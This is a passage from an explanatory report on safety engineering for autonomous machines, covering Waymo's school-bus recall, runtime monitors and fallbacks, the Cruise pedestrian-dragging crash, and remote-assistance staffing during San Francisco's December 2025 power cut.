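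A change in a car's predictions can make an old setting dangerous, as an example with invented penalties shows. Suppose standing still carries a penalty of 10 if the car is blocking a priority vehicle and none if it isn't, while driving past a school bus carries a penalty of 8. If the old prediction method gives a 10 per cent chance that the car is blocking the bus, standing still has an expected penalty of 1, and the car waits. If the new method gives 90 per cent and the penalties stay the same, standing still has an expected penalty of 9, and the car drives past. The penalty of 8 was always far too low, but it did no harm until the predictions changed.

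Testing the prediction software alone might not reveal this problem, since the new method could be more accurate on average and still be wrong about stopped buses. Engineers would need to test the whole system on scenes with school buses and check both its predictions and its choices.

The earliest event that Waymo later attributed to the defect occurred on 22 September 2025, about a week after the company widely deployed the release. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. The company reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations.

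Engineers can discourage a robotaxi from passing a school bus with its stop arm extended by raising the penalty for that manoeuvre, or they can prevent it by deleting all such manoeuvres before scoring begins. Waymo didn't specify in its filing which method it used. Deletion is safer in one respect, because no prediction about other traffic can reverse the decision. Similarly, the Perseverance rover can't take a path that fails its clearance check, however well the path ranks. But a strict rule still depends on detecting the bus and its arm correctly. It could also leave a car waiting indefinitely behind a bus whose arm is stuck out, perhaps with an ambulance behind the car.

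The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses 19 times. In one case, according to the district, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025).

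Waymo said it believed the updated software handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district replied that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo's update. Some of those may have involved cars that didn't yet have the correction, since the installation took until 17 November. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions another incident on 1 December, after the installation was complete. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, Education Week (2026) reported.

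In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date. The problem therefore continued, but it did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the corrected version and its successors for a year. If, for example, there were 18 incidents in the two months before the correction was complete and 22 in the year after, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen from 9 to less than 2. A proper calculation would also need to account for school holidays, fleet growth and unreported incidents.

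The later incidents could also have a different cause. The recall covered cars that stopped or began to stop and then drove on. A car that never registers the flashing lights would also fail to stay stopped for the bus, and the recall's fix would not prevent that. A later software release might also have brought the old fault back, or a remote worker might have given the car wrong advice. NHTSA's investigation is meant to identify the causes.

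### The same software in every car

The school-bus recall also shows how quickly updates to shared software can introduce and fix a fault across a fleet. Any car with the August release could fail in the same kind of situation, and the fix reached all of them within 13 days.

Companies can reduce this risk by giving a new version to a few cars first, but engineers can easily miss a rare fault in a small trial. Suppose a fault appears once in 15,000 trips and each car makes 15 trips a day. In a trial with 100 cars, it would appear about once every ten days, and engineers might take it for a single odd event. It would become obvious only after the whole fleet had the new version, when 3,000 cars would produce it about three times a day.

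Shared software also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. The 13 roadworks events in April and May fell on only three days, because several cars made the same mistake on the same day. If seven cars go wrong at one closure, engineers learn about only one closure. The lack of reported incidents after freeway service returned at the end of July may therefore mean only that the cars met no closures like the ones that caused the mistakes. To test the repair properly, Waymo would have needed many different closures, in simulation or with a specialist at the wheel, including ones with missing cones, unusual signs and police directing traffic.

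## Detecting faults and unfamiliar situations, and stopping safely

A planner can make serious mistakes without any sign of trouble, as Waymo's did when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Engineers therefore add monitors, which check a machine while it runs and trigger a fallback, such as a stop or a restart, when something looks abnormal. Monitors miss some faults and raise false alarms, and the fallback can also do harm.

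### Checks on readings, timing and sensors

The simplest monitor is a range check, which compares a reading with fixed limits. For example, a high motor current may mean that a wheel has jammed. Single readings are often wrong, so designers usually wait for several abnormal ones in a row. If one reading in 100 is wrong by chance and the errors are independent, the probability of three wrong readings in a row is one in a million. The delay hardly matters for a rover moving a few centimetres a second, but a car at freeway speed travels about 3 metres in a tenth of a second.

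Range checks do not work if the program that runs them has frozen, so engineers also use a watchdog timer, a counter that the software has to reset at regular intervals, such as once a second. If the software freezes, the counter runs out and restarts the computer. A watchdog checks only that the program is still running, so it does not catch a program that keeps resetting the timer while steering into a wall.

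Comparing several sensors can expose a reading that is plausible but wrong. If two speed sensors disagree, at least one is faulty, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, the software can use the middle value, such as 10.1 when the sensors read 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 metres per second. This fails when the same cause, such as mud, affects two of them. Software can also compare a sensor's reading with a prediction, as Perseverance's slip check does.

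### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this kind of checking to a whole control program. A complex controller, which may include neural networks that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A much simpler controller runs beside it. The simple controller can do little more than bring the machine to a safe state, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A switch gives it control before the complex controller can put the machine in a state from which the simple one could not recover.

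For a car whose simple controller only brakes, the complex controller may keep control as long as

v · τ + v² / (2a) < D

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and D the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the left side comes to 12 metres, so the switch acts when an obstacle is 12 metres away. On an icy road that allows only 2 m/s², the car would need 27 metres. A switch set for dry asphalt would act 15 metres too late, even if engineers had proved that the controller and the switch work as designed.

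The proof also assumes that D is correct. If D comes from the same perception software that the complex controller uses, and that software misses an obstacle, the switch will not act.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Out-of-distribution detection is the name for methods that flag inputs unlike those on which a model was trained. A common one measures how far a new image lies from the training data. A neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, x. Engineers calculate the average list, μ, over the training images, and a covariance matrix, S, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The distance, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

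M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the detector uses a single number, the distance M is how many standard deviations the image lies from the average. Suppose it instead uses two unrelated numbers, the contrast of the image and the count of sharp corners. Contrast has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the corner count has an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A dusty scene with a contrast of 20 and 250 corners is three standard deviations below average on both, so M = √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. If both numbers follow a normal distribution, only about one training image in 8,000 lies at least that far from the average.

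Another method trains several networks on the same task and raises an alarm when their answers differ widely. It can miss errors that all the networks learned from the same training data.

Engineers can set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction. They collect, say, 999 ordinary scenes from outside the training data, rank them by distance from smallest to largest, and take the 990th value as the threshold. A new ordinary scene then has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it, if conditions have not changed. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detector may still miss many unfamiliar scenes.

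Recent work has applied such monitors to robot arms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns only from successful runs and sets its threshold by conformal prediction. It recognised failures faster and more accurately than the earlier methods it was compared with. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on both successes and failures, which also worked on tasks it had not met in training. But a robot arm can usually pause without endangering anyone, so these results do not show that a car could act on the same alarms. The 2026 evidence from the road is less encouraging, because in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software detected that its cameras were impaired too late or not at all.

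### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the familiar ones. In a million scenes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
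| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | About 10,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each scene lasts a second, the million scenes make up 278 hours of driving, with 36 false alarms an hour. A car that stopped for every alarm would be a hazard, and a person who had to review them all would soon stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 while the system still detected as many real cases.

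Requiring two detectors to agree would help a lot if their errors were unrelated. With the same error rates for both, the million scenes would produce about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. In practice, low sun that confuses one detector will often confuse the other. A car can also respond in stages, slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only if the alarm persists.

In a collapsed building, by contrast, half the scenes might be unlike the training data, and the same detector would then give 475,000 true alarms and 5,000 false ones. Almost every alarm would be correct, but they would come about every two seconds, and the operator already knows the building is unusual. A rover may lose the rest of the day's driving to a false alarm, which is a significant loss but does no harm.

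### Spirit's memory failure

On 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after landing, NASA's Spirit rover stopped sending useful data. Engineers at first suspected a thunderstorm over the tracking station in Australia. For two days they received little more than beeps and fragments. When the rover sent a report on its condition, they learned that its computer had restarted more than 60 times. Spirit had also failed to shut down for the night, which was draining its batteries.

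The cause was in the flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Each time the computer started, it loaded a directory of the files in flash into its working memory. Spirit had accumulated many files, some left over from the flight to Mars, and the directory had outgrown the space available. The resulting error made the computer restart, load the same directory and fail again. Restarting fixes many faults because it clears the working memory, but these files stayed in flash through every restart. The team had already tried to send a program to delete old files, but part of it had not arrived.

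Engineers broke the cycle with a built-in emergency command that made the computer start without using its flash memory. Spirit then ran steadily enough for them to investigate the fault and clear the flash memory, and resumed work in February.

Spirit survived those days because a rover parked on firm ground, with nothing else moving nearby, can wait as long as it has enough energy. A spacecraft in safe mode suspends its normal work, saves power and waits for instructions. The constant restarts were dangerous because they kept Spirit from sleeping, which it needed to do to save power. For example, a rover might collect 900 watt-hours of solar energy per sol and have another 500 in its batteries. If its electronics draw 60 watts around the clock, they use about 1,480 watt-hours per sol and drain the batteries within the first sol. If they draw 60 watts for six hours and 5 watts for the rest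 of the sol, they use about 450 watt-hours, and the rover can wait as long as the sun reaches its panels.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

For a car, moving to a safe place can be the most dangerous part of the fallback. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

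Cruise commissioned two reports. According to Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, one was a law firm's 109-page study, mostly of who knew what and when, and the other was an 86-page technical analysis, published with redactions. The technical analysis, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before those two collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. When the car then hit her, it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged the car's own location.

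According to Cruise's recall filing, which NHTSA published, the car's response to a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped the side, but not when a person may be lying underneath, so the wrong classification led to the wrong manoeuvre.

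The car made its final stop because its software had detected a discrepancy in the wheel speeds, not because it had recognised the woman. This general check on the car's motion limited the harm after the more specific checks had failed.

The software had been tracking a pedestrian just before the collision and did not detect her afterwards, so she was most likely against the car or under it. A rule against moving whenever a tracked person disappears close to the car would have applied regardless of how the software classified the impact.

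Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said that a car with the new software would have remained stationary, according to an NHTSA investigation document. Like Uber when it simulated the Tempe crash, Cruise was judging its repair by a case it already knew. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise says the regulator did so partly because the company failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman.

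The more often a car stays in its lane after a collision, the more often it will be in the ambulance's way.

### Stopped cars in the way of emergency crews

Robotaxis also block roads without having hit anything. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, one resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his home. In March 2026, a Waymo car standing across a road in Austin blocked emergency crews responding to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*.

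On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

A single car may rarely encounter a fire engine at work, but a fleet that makes half a million trips a week will encounter many. Developers can therefore collect examples and train their software directly on emergency scenes, instead of relying on a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which raises many false alarms.

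NHTSA's letter about autonomous vehicles interfering with first responders set no date for a fix, although the headline of *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) gives the end of July as the deadline. NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of that month to hear the developers' solutions, and it threatened enforcement against those that leave significant safety problems unaddressed. The letter named no company and gave no number of incidents, so it can't show how often they happen or whose cars are worst.

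Waymo has to report to a California regulator where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. But Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, writes that the company has redacted these details as confidential. Hatlestad belongs to a climate campaign that wants fewer cars of every kind, but her complaint is sound because outsiders can't estimate how long the cars delay ambulances without knowing the length of each stop.

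### Robotaxis on rail tracks

On 16 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped on the trolley tracks at a station in San Diego's Little Italy district, and the crossing gates came down around it. It then backed through them, and the city's transit agency opened an investigation, KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reported two days later. According to a security guard's account to the local broadcaster CBS8, relayed by the Bosnian news site Mondo, two passengers got out when they saw the gates falling, and the empty car then reversed, breaking the gate and its rear window. Nobody was hurt. The video described in SicurAUTO.it's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello* shows a train passing in the background as the car moves clear of the tracks.

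The car's dangerous mistake was stopping on the tracks. Breaking the gate was probably right, since American rail-safety campaigns tell trapped drivers to do that. A planner with an absolute rule against hitting solid objects would have kept the car between the gates. It is not publicly known whether the car reversed on its own or at a remote worker's suggestion, and Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the event.

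In Austin on 7 March 2026, another empty Waymo car stopped between the stop arm and the tracks at a railroad crossing while a train went by. Waymo said the lights had only just begun to flash, and that stopping before the arm would have meant braking hard enough to risk being hit from behind, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. The company said the car was more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and that the train posed no danger to it. Land Line noted that Texas tells drivers to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the nearest rail.

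Waymo's explanation is physically plausible. A car at 35 mph (56 km/h) needs about 41 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and about 17 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². If the lights begin to flash when it is 30 metres away, it can stop in time only by braking fairly hard. But the car could have approached more slowly, which would have let it stop in time with gentler braking. Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more testing.

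In January 2026, a Waymo car carrying a passenger stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car then drove along the tracks, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle*. The area was under construction, and the city had added the line within the previous year.

### What a fallback must know about its surroundings

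A self-driving car's software must be able to identify places where the car must not stop, such as rail tracks and fire-station exits. These stay in one place, so engineers can mark them on a map, much as Perseverance's team marks keepout zones. The Phoenix case suggests how important it is to keep such a map current. The car should also not enter a rail crossing unless the far side already has room for the whole car, because once it is on the tracks, even a minor fault could strand it there.

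If the car has to move to reach a safe place, it needs a path that does not depend on whatever has just failed. The software can calculate an escape path in every planning cycle and store it while the sensors still work. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 m/s² takes five seconds and 37.5 metres to stop. The stored path therefore has to be clear for at least that distance, and the software has to predict the surrounding traffic for those five seconds. If the cameras fail, the car can follow the stored path to the end, though it cannot react to anyone who steps into the way.

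After stopping, the car must determine when it may move again. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a retelling of the recall filing on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, describes the crash on 8 May 2026 that led to Waymo's recall over police hand signals. According to this account, cross-traffic hid the officer, the intersection then looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Like the Cruise car, it had stopped correctly and did harm when it set off again. In both cases, the reason to stay stopped was still present but out of the sensors' view.

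Regulators could test for this. NHTSA has begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that such standards should require manufacturers to list high-risk situations and demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops. That would be useful, but the software can also report high confidence when it is wrong. A test of the fallback should therefore give the software a false classification of an impact, or a false position, and check whether the resulting manoeuvre is still harmless. After a collision with a person, the car would usually pass by staying still until someone has looked underneath. Staying still on a rail crossing could be fatal, so the software would have to detect that the car was on the tracks and call for human help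 at once.

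## What remote human operators do, and when they are overloaded

A machine that requests human help needs someone to answer correctly and in time. Rover teams have hours to prepare their instructions, while a robotaxi's remote adviser has seconds. Most disaster robots have a person at the controls throughout.

### The daily planning cycle on Mars

A rover's drive normally goes through five steps.

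1. **Data down.** After the day's drive, the rover sends pictures, its position and readings on its own condition to a spacecraft in orbit, which relays them to Earth.
2. **Plan.** Engineers check where the rover stopped and why. Scientists choose what to study next, and rover drivers set the waypoints (a job that Claude did for two drives in December 2025), keepout zones and slip limits.
3. **Simulate.** The drivers run the commands on a software model of the rover, and colleagues review them.
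4. **Send.** Antennas on Earth transmit the commands, usually in time for the rover's next morning.
5. **Wait.** The rover drives by itself, and the team learns the result after the next relay.

A Mars rover team spends most of its day on planning and on waiting for an orbiter to pass over the rover. The radio delay, up to 22 minutes each way, takes up only a small part. A sol, or Martian day, is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so the rover's evening drifts around the clock in a little over five weeks. Unless the team's shifts drift with it, the data sometimes arrive too late for the team to plan a new drive, and the rover loses a sol of driving.

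This cycle is slow but unlikely to overload the operators. Each rover has its own team, which can receive a request for help about once a sol, and a late answer usually means only lost driving time. The teams also know in advance when they will lose contact with every rover at once. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals, so the teams leave the rovers with simple instructions for roughly two weeks.

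### How a robotaxi gets advice

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compared its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a procedure for robotaxis.

1. **The car asks.** When the software meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, sometimes even though it could proceed confidently.
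2. **A dispatch system finds an agent.** It picks someone who is free and certified for that type of question.
3. **The agent answers.** The answer may be a simple "yes" or "no", or a suggested path around an obstacle.
4. **The car decides.** Its software compares the advice with what the sensors detect and can follow, delay or reject it.
5. **The agent moves on.** The next question may come from a different car in a different city.

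Waymo's remote operators take seconds, on average, to answer a car's request for help, and Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of these requests before the answer arrives. Nobody watches a particular car continuously.

A specialised team in the United States handles collisions involving Waymo cars. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student and stopped in its lane. The student suffered minor injuries. The NTSB reported that an agent in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent could therefore assess the scene before the car moved, which would have helped in the Cruise crash of 2023. But Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars will pull over after a collision even without an agent's confirmation, so the software may still have to recognise by itself that someone is under the car.

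Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The median one-way delay for messages between a car and an agent centre is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), but Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Each week, 70 agents on duty around the clock provided about 706,000 minutes of work, and the cars made over 400,000 paid trips. Human help therefore averaged less than 1.8 minutes per trip, even if no agent was ever idle. The true figure must be lower, because agents who were always busy couldn't answer new questions within seconds.

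The companies' letters and their later answers to the senator's office give the following picture.

| Company | One-way delay | Location of staff | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, so far used only in training |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
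| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | Nevada | No |
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |

The senator's report treats these differences as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. It also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half the total, need only a local driving licence. Waymo says it trains them in American road rules.

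The 100-millisecond difference in delay between Waymo's centres is probably unimportant when agents are giving advice. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels 1.3 metres in that time, and it may already have stopped to wait for an answer. Delay matters much more for Tesla, whose staff can steer its cars. The longest waits occur when too few agents are free, as happened in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

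A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the outage left many of Waymo's cars at a standstill. At a dead traffic signal, the cars sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

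Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo started calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power. Around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told the cars to park or return in waves. Axios reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for this after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

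Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to collect the car in the rest. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stalled more than once. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops.

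The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, over three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although having a car wait in an intersection for a reply is also a software design choice.

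The delays affected emergency crews. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in their way, holding up one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency crews had to move. Both accounts can be correct, because a car can delay an ambulance without crews having to move the car.

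Waymo first refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the number of stops. At a city hearing in March 2026 it apologised, but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### Why the queue grew

The number of machines that one person can support, often called the fan-out, depends on how long a machine works alone between requests, T, and how long each request takes, H:

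N = (T + H) / H

In a fleet of 800 cars, each car might drive for 10 minutes and then need one minute of help. N is then 11, so 70 agents can support 770 cars. When all 800 are driving, they make 80 requests a minute and the agents can clear only 70, so at first the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. It levels off at about 30 cars, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Each car then waits roughly 26 seconds, which other drivers would hardly notice.

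Now suppose a power cut makes every car need help after two minutes of driving. N falls to 3, so 70 agents can support only 210 cars. The queue levels off at 590 cars, each waiting more than eight minutes, while 140 cars drive and 70 get help. It would come close to that level within ten minutes. These inputs are invented, and Waymo's filing does not give the number of agents on duty that night. But the example shows how a service that copes well on ordinary days can leave most of its cars stopped when they need help five times as often.

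Companies can easily miss this risk when they plan their staffing. Waymo's letter to the senator says the company bases staffing on request rates by city and time of day, together with expected trips and mileage. On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. If 800 cars each need one minute of help an hour, about 13 agents are busy on average. The number varies by roughly the square root of the average, and a company that adds three times that variation to the average needs about 24 agents, or 80 per cent more than the average. For 8,000 cars, an average of 133 agents are busy, and the company needs about 168, only 26 per cent more.

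As the fleet grows, the company therefore seems to need proportionally fewer spare staff to be just as safe on ordinary days. But a larger fleet staffed this way takes longer to answer every car if one event makes them all ask for help at once. In that case, 24 agents need 33 minutes to answer 800 cars, while 168 agents need 48 minutes to answer 8,000.

A queue of requests can also grow because waiting cars block others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed this among robotaxis in pictures of the power cut. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that the company may have handled its requests in a poor order, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. If three cars are stopped in a line, for example, an agent who answers the last car first achieves nothing, because the cars in front still block it.

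Smith also questions how the industry would classify such a car. On the usual scale of automation, a Level 4 vehicle can reach a safe state without human help. Smith says a car that waits for advice in a live lane, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

### What Waymo changed and what critics want

After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they send fewer requests. Marking a region is more promising than hiring more agents, since one person's decision can replace hundreds of separate responses. In the power-cut example, supporting all 800 cars would take 267 agents, but 39 would be enough if the marking cut requests to one per car every 20 minutes.

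The remedy works only if someone has anticipated the event and the cars can still receive messages about it. An earthquake could damage roads, signals and mobile networks at the same time. Koopman said regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Missy Cummings called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. Both want companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, which makes sense because one event can affect many cars at once.

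Waymo told the utilities commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue to address in the current rulemaking. It said its cars had handled most dark traffic signals successfully and that a team of incident managers was on duty day and night. At the March hearing, Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain said the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents when necessary. Another representative could not say how many staff Waymo had added for sudden surges. The city also wanted its alerts about emergency scenes to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing.

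Companies can also limit the number of cars on the road. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will call in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Taking cars off the road helps most before they get stuck. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests began to surge. By then, the cars had helped block the streets they had to drive through to park.

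The emergency hotline had its own queue, so sending more advice to the cars would not have directly shortened it. KQED reported that a 2024 California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait was more than 100 times that limit.

### The wrong answer at a school bus

Fast advice can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

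Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The moving traffic may have misled the agent, but the NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has not determined the cause. Two months earlier, Waymo had finished installing the software fix from its school-bus recall. The fix could not prevent the illegal pass because the car had stopped correctly and the agent's advice set it moving again.

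Senator Markey asks in his report whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received outdated pictures over a slow connection. The NTSB had already reported that the agent was in Michigan, and the senator's findings describe only Waymo's overseas agents as lacking US licences, so distance from the United States does not explain the mistake. The report makes a stronger point about the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. Waymo gave the senator an example in which a car delayed following a suggested path because it had detected an approaching cyclist. In Austin, however, the agent supplied a fact that the car could not determine with confidence, so its software had less basis for rejecting the answer.

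A car could still treat such an answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose its software is 90 per cent sure the bus is loading, and agents answer this question wrongly one time in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bus is loading is still about 8 per cent after a "No". If passing a loading bus carries a penalty of 100 and waiting a penalty of 3, the car should wait and ask again. If the software had been only 50 per cent sure, the probability would fall to 1 per cent and the car should go. The NTSB's account does not include the software's estimate.

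Another safeguard would be to have a second agent confirm any "No" about a school bus, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait. If each agent is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. The check also takes up a second agent's time, so it would be practical for a question about school buses but not for every dark signal in a power cut.

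Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This may help with careless agents, but it will not prevent errors caused by a misleading question or picture. On 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry and announced that he was preparing a bill to regulate it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

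### Driving a robot through rubble

In a collapsed building, a person usually controls the robot directly, in a cycle that takes seconds.

1. **Look.** The operator watches live video from the robot, often with a colleague who concentrates on the search.
2. **Interpret.** They work out which way the robot is facing and what the shapes on the screen are.
3. **Move.** The operator drives the robot a short distance or turns its camera.
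4. **Reconsider.** If something unexpected appears, they change the plan at once.

Researchers once regarded live control as a stopgap until robots could carry out a task alone and come back. Experience after the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed that view, according to *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) by the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR). Responders preferred live control for almost every task, even with drones and boats, because they are short of time and every disaster has surprises. A responder who notices an odd shape, for example, wants to look at it immediately. If the robot has a microphone and a speaker, the team can also call out to survivors, listen for an answer and let a doctor talk to them.

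Driving and searching at the same time is difficult, however. Robots that go into rubble can be as small as a shoe box, so their cameras show a broken building from close to the ground. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip only 1.15 metres wide at a distance of one metre. The operator can miss a victim's arm just outside the picture, and must also remember where the robot has already looked. Attention can fail even when the view is good. In exercises, people working alone sometimes drove right past a victim in front of the robot.

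Murphy cites experiments in which two responders with one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one working alone. One can steer while the other searches, much as a passenger looks for house numbers while the driver watches the traffic. Before 2001, many researchers assumed that the challenge was to let one person drive two or more robots.

### Stress and fatigue

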